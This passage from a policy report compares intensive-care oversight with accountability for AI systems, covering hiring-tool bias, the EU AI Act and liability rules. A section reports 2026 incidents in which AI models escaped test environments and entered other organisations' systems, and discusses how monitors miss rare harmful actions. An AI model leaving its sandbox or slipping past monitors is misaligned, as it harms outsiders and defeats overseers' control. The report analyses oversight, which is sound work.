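Pooling the results of many employers shrinks the standard error, but the gap stays the same size:

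| Employers pooled | Applicants per group | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1.0 point | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.9 |

Researchers often take a difference seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. Pooled data from about 32 employers would have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, and with 100 employers the gap would be very hard to explain by chance. Each employer could check its own figures honestly every year and find nothing, even though about 200 older applicants missed out across the 100 employers.

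Combining all employers' applicants can mislead, though, just as raw death rates mislead when one intensive care unit has sicker patients. If younger people apply more often to employers that select a large share of applicants, their combined selection rate will be higher even if every employer treats the age groups equally. Comparing the age groups within each employer and then combining the differences corrects for this.

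Combined figures can also hide a fault. If the tool favours older applicants for some jobs and younger ones for others, the two effects may cancel out. Sellers mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Whoever pools the data therefore has to look at each kind of job as well as the total.

### Who has the data

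Workday stores its customers' applicant data and can see which customers have switched on AI features, so it seems the obvious party to do this. But its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential personal data without a court order. With a customer's consent, it can find the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

The plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to hand over the applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026 because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Meanwhile, some of the third parties subpoenaed for the same data had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. This is the problem of many hands applied to evidence, because each party pointed to another.

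Workday tests its tools for bias, but Beeler ruled that the test data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies arrange their own tests through lawyers too. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test more, since the results are less likely to be used against them. It could also let a developer find a fault, and fix it or not, without its customers learning that they had been turning people away unfairly.

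Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports it had prepared for the government about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these reports might show what it knew about differences between groups. But Workday's own hiring is a small sample compared with the hiring of all its customers.

Applicants are the least able to notice a pattern. Claims Journal reports that many don't know when an employer has used AI, which may be one reason there have been few lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley, but it had never sued an employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

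### When every employer makes the same mistake

Researchers call many organisations' reliance on the same model algorithmic monoculture. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting sameness, along with fewer choices and dispersed responsibility, among the harms of AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide each other with models, data and tools.

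When employers share a hiring tool, more qualified people can be rejected everywhere they apply, even if the tool makes no more mistakes than separate tools would. Suppose ten employers each use a different tool that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the mistakes are independent, only about six in a million qualified applicants will be rejected by all ten. That number rises to 300,000 if the employers share one tool that makes the same mistake about the same person every time.

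In both cases, each employer wrongly rejects 30 per cent of its qualified applicants, so no employer can tell from its own results that some people are rejected everywhere.

Workday's customers are probably somewhere in between. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant with each job posting, so the same person can be a "strong" match for one job and a "low" match for another. Some employers don't use it. Buying from different vendors would help only if their products really differ, and two rival hiring tools built on the same language model could share its mistakes.

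Finding out which organisations might share a fault requires knowing who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 major model developers and searched the web month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs about them. They then used a language model to extract relationships from each document, such as supplying a model, investing or forming a partnership. Their public dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and covers about 9,700 organisations.

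The map could help trace a fault in a widely used model to the companies that build on it. It is less useful for a case like Mobley's, because it covers large developers most completely and leaves out private deals, and employers rarely announce that they have turned on a screening feature. The map also records business relationships, not how well the products work, so someone would still need the hiring data.

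### What an employer can see and Workday cannot

Employers are less helpless than the statistics suggest. Many faults are obvious to someone who knows the job. A hospital manager who reads twenty applications that scored "low" may notice that the tool doesn't recognise the name of a foreign nursing qualification. She can see that this is wrong without any statistics, and she can switch the tool off the same afternoon. A very large employer may also have enough applicants to detect a small gap on its own.

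Workday, by contrast, sells the tool and is defending itself against a lawsuit over it. If Workday alone judged whether the tool was fair, employers would depend on a company with strong reasons to say it was. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to test for disparate impact regularly, and to negotiate access to their scoring data and the vendor's bias tests before they sign a contract.

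But the hospital manager can spot the problem only if someone reads the rejected applications. Sellers cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which half of employers said their tools automatically rejected up to 50 per cent of applications before any human review. Dropping a tool can also be expensive once a company has built its routines around it. Hopkins and colleagues describe this kind of lock-in among companies that build applications on a particular model.

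Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between halting a harm and repairing it. An employer that switches the tool off halts the harm only for its own applicants, and only Workday can repair Candidate Skills Match for everyone who uses it. Unless the manager reported the fault and Workday acted on it, the tool would still give the nursing qualification no weight at other hospitals.

Employers could help find the less obvious faults without sharing anyone's CV. For each type of job, an employer would report how many people in each age group applied and how many it selected. Workday, a regulator or an independent auditor could then compare the groups within each employer and combine the results. Someone would have to collect the figures and warn every employer of any gap between age groups, but none of the rulings in Mobley's case up to July 2026 made anyone responsible for this.

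## The EU AI Act: duties divided along the chain

The rulings in Mobley's case made no one responsible for comparing results across employers and warning them about a gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns parts of that job to particular companies in advance. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI inside products such as medical devices. The home insurer's tool for summarising letters is probably not high-risk, because for private insurance the Act lists only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

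### From the model to the job applicant

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose language model, and another uses it to build a tool that rates applications for hospital jobs. A German hospital buys the tool, and Katrin, in the personnel office, uses it to choose whom to interview. Amina, a nurse who trained abroad, applies for a job there.

EU law calls both the model's developer and the tool maker "providers", but gives them different duties.

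| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Document how it trained and tested the model, and inform companies that build on it |
| Tool maker | Check the tool before sale, then track how it performs and correct faults |
| Hospital (the deployer) | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the tool, keep logs, suspend the tool if it presents a risk |
| Katrin (the user) | Only those the hospital gives her |

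Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets out the tool maker's duties. Before selling the tool, the maker must have a quality management system and technical documentation, assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and register it. The maker of a hiring tool does this assessment itself, without an outside examiner. After the sale, the maker must keep the logs it controls and fix faults.

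The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the tool and tell the tool maker and the authorities.

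Katrin therefore combines expertise with authority, as an intensivist does, but her authority is much narrower. She can disregard a rating, and perhaps switch the tool off, but she cannot change how it works. The hospital also decides how much time she gets. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a trained checker with hundreds of mostly accurate ratings to review will let some wrong ones through.

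In the Workday example, a manager who switched off a faulty tool protected only her own hospital's applicants. Under Article 26, her hospital may have to report the fault, and the tool maker could then correct it for every hospital.

### Where knowledge gets lost

The model developer writes its documents for everyone who builds on the model, so they are general. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer that must record known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Amina's model developer may know that the model handles some languages badly, but it has had no reason to test the model on nursing certificates.

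The tool maker can ask its suppliers for more information. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may publish optional contract templates. OpenAI tells customers to request its model documentation through an online form.

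More knowledge is lost between the tool maker and the hospital. The hospital gets instructions for using the tool, but not the model developer's documents. It monitors the tool based on those instructions, and Katrin cannot learn from them about a weakness that the tool maker never discovered.

Information also has to travel back up the chain. The tool maker must collect and analyse data on how its product performs after the sale. It could then find a two-point gap between age groups that no single hospital would notice, but only if it has the hospitals' results. Its logs may show that Amina's rating was low, but not that the hospital then spent five months failing to fill the post.

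The hospital must at least tell Amina that it is using AI to help make a decision about her. Many American applicants never find out when AI is used this way.

Real chains can be longer than this one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that they are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

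### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. If Katrin's hospital used a general chatbot instead of the hiring tool to rate applications, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

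The chatbot's maker, as the original provider, would normally have to help. Under the 2026 wording shown in the European Commission's *Article 25*, it must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Trade secrets can also limit what it shares.

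The hospital could then have all the provider's duties while knowing very little of what the provider knows about the system. The exemption is fair to a chatbot maker that has told customers not to use its product for hiring, but it doesn't help Amina, whose application goes through a system that nobody with inside knowledge has checked for that use.

### The duties that apply in December 2026

Most of the duties in Amina's case do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to start.

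| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Model developers document general-purpose models and inform companies that build on them | Already in force |
| Developers of the most advanced models assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Already in force |
| Nobody may supply or use AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
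| Tool makers and deployers follow the high-risk rules for hiring, credit and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Companies follow the high-risk rules for AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for deployers come from *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the date of the new ban comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

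The hospital and the tool maker have another year before they must follow the high-risk rules, although discrimination and data protection law already apply to them. The AI Office can already act against the model developer, the company furthest from Amina in the chain and the one that knows least about hospital jobs.

### Compensation from several companies

A second EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product.

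Suppose Ruth's hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, and a defect in the underlying model leads to her getting an overdose. Ruth could claim against the software company and the model's developer, whose model is a component of the software. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the software company is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or its representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies the product after it goes on sale can be liable as a manufacturer too.

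The model's developer can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in how the software company designed its product. The hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using the software, so Ruth would have to claim against it under national law.

The directive also requires a manufacturer whose defective product helped cause an injury to compensate the victim in full, even if the actions of someone outside the chain contributed. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation.

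Claimants should also find it easier to get evidence. Once they have a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely.

But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help Amina, or the insurer's customer with the damaged ceiling. It also excludes products that were already on the market on 9 December 2026. The threat of paying in full gives every company a reason to be careful, but it does not put any of them in charge of watching the whole system.

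### The argument that no company sees the whole system

Reed and colleagues think that nobody is in a position to know and control the risks along the whole chain. Regulators usually assume that the company they regulate knows its risks and can control them. With AI, each company knows only its own part of the chain, and the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically skilled than its developer.

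Better communication would solve only part of this problem. A supplier may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons, but it may also not know that it created one. Other risks arise only when the parts are combined. For instance, it may be reasonable for the model to shorten long CVs and for the hiring tool to give no credit for a qualification it cannot find, but together they could reject Amina because the model cut the certificate on page four of her CV.

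Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should not make one company responsible for everything, because it would then be liable for things it could neither know nor control. They want the regulated organisation that uses the AI (the "user" in their paper, the "deployer" in EU law) to remain primarily responsible, because it governs the setting in which the AI acts. The other companies' duties should match what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

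The paper also calls for oversight while a system is running. It argues that this oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have "visibility, expertise, authority, and practical capacity to act", which is close to a description of an intensivist at the bedside. It predicts that other AI systems will have to do most of this monitoring because human reviewers could not keep up.

Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped fund the research. Keeping customers primarily responsible suits a supplier, but the proposal to regulate suppliers more closely does not, so the funding is a weak reason to doubt the argument.

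A lead party may still be a good idea despite this argument. An intensivist also lacks complete information, but can phone the surgeon, order a blood test and stop a drug. A hospital that uses an AI tool often cannot make its suppliers answer a question or run a test. The law could give hospitals that power without making them liable for all their suppliers' mistakes.

### The case for one lead party

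One reason to have a lead party is to avoid duplicated work. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) acknowledges that it can be useful to give one company, such as the system's maker, primary responsibility for compliance before a sale. It argues that rigid roles are counterproductive after the sale, when unforeseen harms are likely, and that accountability should then extend across the whole chain.

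Intensive care suggests a different answer for the period after the sale. A patient's condition, like a fault in an AI system, is hard to foresee, and patients in Seoul did better once the two intensivists were in charge. An unexpected fault won't be on anyone's list of duties, so someone needs general responsibility for dealing with such faults.

Having a lead party also makes responsibility harder to evade. Under EU data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for what its software does with that data. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence. By then the authority had done serious and lasting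 damage to people's lives.

A customer that is held responsible can also get information that suppliers would otherwise keep to themselves. In another example from Reed and colleagues, Britain's financial regulator requires banks and similar firms to make sure that their IT suppliers disclose important problems and give inspectors access. Suppliers responded by offering contracts written for financial firms. One hospital has far less bargaining power than the banking industry, so its regulator would probably have to impose a similar rule on all hospitals.

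This approach can put careful companies at a disadvantage, because monitoring an AI closely produces evidence that the company knew about a fault. A company that hardly looks, as Uber hardly looked at its recordings, can plead ignorance. A lead party therefore needs a duty to monitor its AI, as well as liability for what goes wrong.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in 2026 show what can happen when there is hardly any chain. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three other organisations.

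OpenAI had trained the models, was running them, and could stop the tests at any time. It did not have to wait for another company's documents. Yet an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

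A company that fills every role can still divide oversight among several people, just as a single hospital can run an open unit. OpenAI's staff had both expertise and authority, but there may have been no one whose job was to connect the May warning with the June alert and answer for the decision to continue. Or OpenAI may have had such a person, who made the wrong decision, in which case the failure is evidence against relying on a single overseer.

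Anthropic's tests did involve a second company, Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this, although Anthropic says that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

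Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in effect making itself the lead party after the event.

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500, and incidents this rare are hard to spot. If a monitor caught all six and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others, it would produce about 141 false alarms, and only 4 per cent of its alarms would be real. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters makes a similar point about monitoring the reasoning that models write down. Signs of trouble that are obvious in a single record may be useless as an alarm across millions of them. This difficulty does not excuse the decision in June, because staff had received an alert and looked into it.

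### The Commission's response

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to developers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 9 October, its panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

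A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that the Commission can fine a company just for withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of its model.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. On 6 December, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

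### The dispute over the research exemption

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, quotes the exemption in Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *Recital 25*, part of the Act's preamble and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exemption to tests of future products, so companies that rely on it cannot easily be accused of stretching a rule meant for universities.

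Küsters argues that the OpenAI incident probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to models on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

Stanciuc reports a different view from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading fits the law's purpose better than it fits the wording. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to guard against loss of control, and outsiders suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption explicitly mentions testing, and a court may be reluctant to fine a company for something the law appears to exclude.

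The Commission may have a stronger case over Anthropic's tests. One of the three models was an internal research model, like OpenAI's, but the other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were not just research models. If either was already on the EU market when it was tested, the exemption would not cover that test, because it applies only to activity before release.

Two other limits on the exemption might apply here. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials with human participants and official approval, and neither company had planned to test anything on outsiders. Apollo Research also says it is uncertain how the Act applies when a developer uses a general-purpose model only inside its own company. If that counted as putting the model into service, the exemption would end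 sooner.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that happen before a model's release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and certified ones. Without a similar rule for AI, the public depends on companies to disclose these incidents voluntarily, at a stage when the developer may be the only party monitoring the model.

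## What the cases have in common and where the comparison with AI fails

In June 2026 OpenAI had the expertise, the authority and the staff on hand to stop its own test, but it let the test continue. The table compares that case with the other main ones on the four things that change when a hospital changes an intensive care unit from open to closed.

| Case | Expertise | Responsibility | Authority | Presence | What happened |
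|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, before closure | Two intensivists | Patient's own physician | Patient's own physician | Intensivists saw each patient daily | 35.2% died in the unit |
| Seoul, after closure | The same two intensivists | Intensivists | Intensivists | An intensivist all day on weekdays | 31.2% died, though patients were sicker |
| Project IMPACT, patients under intensivists | Intensivists | Intensivists | Intensivists | Unknown | More deaths than under other doctors |
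| TELESCOPE | Remote intensivist | Local doctors | Local doctors | Remote intensivist on about half of patients' days | No clear change in deaths or length of stay |
| Pairs of checkers in the laboratory | Equal | Shared | Shared | Both | No gain over one checker in some experiments, a large gain in another |
| Tempe crash | Uber's engineers | The operator, in practice | Operator could stop the car, Uber decided the rest | Operator, who was looking down | A pedestrian died |
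| Workday's hiring tools | Workday | Each employer (Workday's share is in dispute) | Employers can switch tools off, Workday can change them | Employers' staff | Nobody has to compare results across employers |
| Hiring tool under the EU AI Act | Model developer and tool maker | Divided | Divided | Hospital staff | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Staff looked into an alert and let the test continue |

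Only the Seoul rows show the same place before and after a change. The other cases differ in so many ways that we can use them to suggest explanations but not to choose between them.

Anyone who argues from intensive care to a single accountable overseer for AI needs five claims to be true:

1. Closed units do better than open ones.
2. They do better because one party is responsible.
3. AI oversight today resembles an open unit.
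4. An AI overseer could have an intensivist's knowledge, authority and time.
5. A single overseer causes no new harm that outweighs the gain.

If each of the five claims is 80 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. A single overseer might still be a good idea for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

### Closed units do better

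The most useful comparisons are between closed units and units where intensivists only gave advice. Patients did better in the closed units in Seoul, in the American community hospital where the same intensivists worked in both kinds of unit, and in the Korean sepsis survey. Project IMPACT found the opposite, but its intensivists may have treated patients sicker than their scores showed. The survey of 69 American centres found no clear difference.

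Closing an intensive care unit probably reduces deaths, but without a randomised trial the size of the benefit is uncertain. Suppose 15 of every 100 patients die in an open unit. If the true odds ratio is between 0.65 and 0.9, closing the unit would save between one and five of them. Saving even one is well worth it in a hospital, but when the same arrangement is applied to AI, new drawbacks could easily outweigh a benefit that small.

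### Single responsibility is the reason

The cases give little evidence that responsibility alone is enough. Uber's operator was held responsible for a crash but could not restore the safeguards that Uber had removed. But one crash doesn't show that making her responsible was useless, because nobody knows how many crashes Uber's operators prevented.

Expertise and presence have also had disappointing results on their own. Remote advice in TELESCOPE and extra night intensivists in SUNSET-ICU brought no clear benefit, though neither trial was decisive. Patients in Seoul did better when the intensivists gained responsibility, authority and hours in the unit together, so the evidence favours the combination. Responsibility may matter mostly because it comes with authority.

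The main rival explanation for the results of closed units is good routines. If patients benefit from daily plans and team rounds, companies that share an AI system might gain more from regular joint reviews than from appointing a leader. In the Brazilian trial, checklists and daily goals did not reduce deaths, which is some evidence against this explanation.

In the laboratory experiments, people who shared a task stayed careful when they expected individual feedback. The experiments therefore support accountability, but not the idea that only one person can be accountable.

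### AI oversight today resembles an open unit

An open unit is better organised than much of AI oversight, because Ruth has a surgeon who formally answers for all of her care and the home insurer's customer has no such person. American hiring is closer to an open unit, because each employer answers for its own decisions. OpenAI's test doesn't fit the comparison, because one company filled every role.

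The best match is British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks, insurers and advisers treat their customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers still have their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments. The firm is in the position of Ruth's surgeon, who answers for the result while relying on specialists. The FCA also has expectations of the specialists, in this case technology providers, which its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers along with financial firms.

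But Ruth's surgeon and kidney specialist both examine her, whereas the model's developer never sees the insurer's letters. Reed and colleagues use the term "recipient" for a person who experiences what the AI does without having any part in it. Ruth's daughters can stop a doctor in the corridor, but a recipient may not even know that an AI was involved.

A hospital that switches to a closed unit can also hire from an established profession. Intensivists have years of training in looking after critically ill patients, whatever the original disease. There is no equivalent profession trained to take over any company's AI system, so someone would have to create the job as well as fill it.

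### An AI overseer could have an intensivist's knowledge, authority and time

This is the weakest of the five claims.

An intensive care unit can compare its deaths with the number that a severity score predicts. AI has no agreed equivalent. An agent might pay the wrong supplier, leak a medical record or reject a good job applicant, and these harms have no common unit. Many are never discovered. A tool that handles harder cases will also make more mistakes, just as a unit with sicker patients has more deaths. Without an agreed measure, nobody can repeat the Seoul study for AI oversight in general, and an overseer could do a bad job for years before anyone could prove it.

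The insurer could measure how often it wrongly refuses claims by taking a random sample of 1,000, grading their difficulty, and having experienced handlers decide them again from the original letters without seeing the AI's summaries. If the insurer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims, the sample would usually give a figure between 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. Comparing claims of the same difficulty would show whether a change in oversight had helped. The measure applies only within one kind of work, so it couldn't show whether the claims tool was safer than a hiring tool.

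An AI system is also harder to learn from than a patient. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI's explanation of its own reasoning may be untrue, and that one failure is weak evidence of whether the system will fail the same way again. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it interacts with other people and systems. An intensivist has a large body of medical knowledge that applies to every patient, so what she learns from one patient's falling blood pressure helps her treat the next.

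Local knowledge is also harder for an AI developer to obtain. Reed and colleagues say that the organisations using an AI understand best how they will use it and what could go wrong if it failed, much as Ruth's surgeon knows her abdomen best. An intensivist can phone the surgeon about one patient, but a developer with thousands of business customers cannot phone them about every doubtful case.

A developer's authority over its model depends on how it distributes the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor, update or switch off those copies. The overseer of such a model would have to be the company that builds a product with it or puts it to use. The British rule for self-driving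 cars would still work, because the authorised company is responsible for the car no matter who wrote the software.

Time is the hardest part of the intensivist's job to copy. Suppose, in an invented example, that one company's AI agents take 100 million actions a day and an automated monitor flags 0.1 per cent of them for a person to check. That is 100,000 actions. If one person can review 200 a day, the company needs

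100,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 200 = 500 reviewers

on duty every day. It would have to employ 700 people if each worked five days a week. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer would have 2.4 minutes for each action. An intensivist with 15 patients, the number of beds in the unit in Van, would have 32 minutes for each patient over the same hours and would see many of them again the next day.

If one flagged action in 100 is a real problem, each reviewer sees 198 false alarms and two real problems a day. People are bad at this kind of work, as the NTSB noted after the Tempe crash. The reviewers never see the 99.9 million actions that the monitor did not flag. If one in 100,000 of those is harmful, the monitor misses about 1,000 harmful actions a day. Checking a random 100,000 of the unflagged actions would take another 500 people and would find about one harmful one. It would be cheaper to plant known problems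 among the actions and measure how many the monitor catches.

No single person could do this job, so the overseer has to be an organisation, and software has to do most of its watching.

### No new harm outweighs the gain

The developer knows the most about its model, so it is the obvious candidate for overseer, but it has a conflict of interest. It earns money when customers use the model, so it loses money when it pauses the service. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed its car's braking to avoid false alarms. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, and a surgeon may be slow to admit that his own operation has gone wrong. But closing a unit takes control away from that surgeon, while putting the developer in charge would give control to the party that would lose the most from a pause. An independent overseer would avoid the conflict but know less about the model.

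A single overseer can also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model with a serious fault, and any overseer has a 1 per cent chance of missing it. If each company has its own overseer, working independently of the others, about ten companies will keep the fault, and very rarely more than 20. If one overseer covers them all, there is a 99 per cent chance that none keeps it and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

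The average is ten companies in both cases. If the harm adds up from company to company, neither arrangement is better. But if 1,000 investment firms sell the same shares on the same morning, they do far more than 1,000 times the damage of one firm selling. In markets like this, having many overseers is safer.

The advantage of separate overseers is smaller than this example suggests, because the companies already share a model. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and data may settle on the same strategy without agreement between firms. They also warn that reliance on a few cloud and model suppliers creates single points of failure. An overseer who sees all 1,000 companies is more likely to notice such a pattern than one who sees only one.

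Other people may also check less once they know someone else is in charge. If a hospital manager believes the hiring tool's maker is watching for unfair ratings, she may stop reading the rejected applications. A single overseer would therefore do more good if deployers still had to check their own results.

### Who answers inside the organisation

If the overseer is an organisation with 700 reviewers, someone still has to decide who is accountable when the reviewers miss something, a problem OpenAI had in June.

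After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, quotes the commission's warning that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers Regime, which makes individual managers accountable, began in banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

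Under this regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map of who manages what. The chief of operations, for example, is responsible for internal operations and technology, and a senior manager must be responsible for the firm's approach to outsourcing. Senior managers can delegate work, but they must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control, and regulators can punish them personally if they don't.

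The regime therefore makes one named person responsible for each important task, rather than one person for the whole bank. It resembles a hospital with several closed units, each with its own intensivist. As in intensive care, the post matters more than the person who holds it, and some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff.

In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. But they were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advises caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample covered less than 10 per cent of the institutions concerned. In a separate survey, the share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. That is more convincing,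 but there was no comparison group of banks without the regime, and most of the hospital conversions also lacked a comparison group.

In about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA only 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior management posts. Senior managers may have behaved well, or firms may have avoided formal discipline that they would have to report. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more careful decisions and better records, while others said managers avoided risks and called in lawyers to protect themselves. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant the regime had failed.

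None of this evidence shows whether customers lost less money or banks became less likely to collapse, the outcomes that would correspond to deaths in intensive care.

One enforcement case is close to the problem of overseeing another company's AI. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its IT systems with the help of an outside supplier, and the move went badly wrong. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB had enough assurance from the supplier before the move, according to City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. The bank had to pay £48.65 million, according to the PRA's announcement. Abarca's job covered the whole relationship with the supplier, whereas the operator in Tempe could do little more than brake.

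### The Mills Review and AI that acts by itself

In July 2026, the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, a study of how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) describes the review's five roles for people who work with AI. The last column of the table below applies these roles to the home insurer.

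| Human role | What the AI does | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | The handler asks for a summary of one letter |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | The handler and the AI work through a claim together |
| Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the person | The AI recommends a decision and the handler advises on unusual points |
| Approver | Prepares the work for sign-off | The AI drafts a refusal and the handler approves it |
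| Observer | Carries out approved kinds of action | The AI refuses claims within set limits while the handler monitors it |

The Mills Review concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. When people only approve or observe, the AI is harder to understand and may drift, which makes it harder to say which senior manager is really responsible, or for that manager to prove they took reasonable steps. The review doesn't recommend a new senior post for AI, and no respondent wanted to change the basic model of accountability. It suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and during use.

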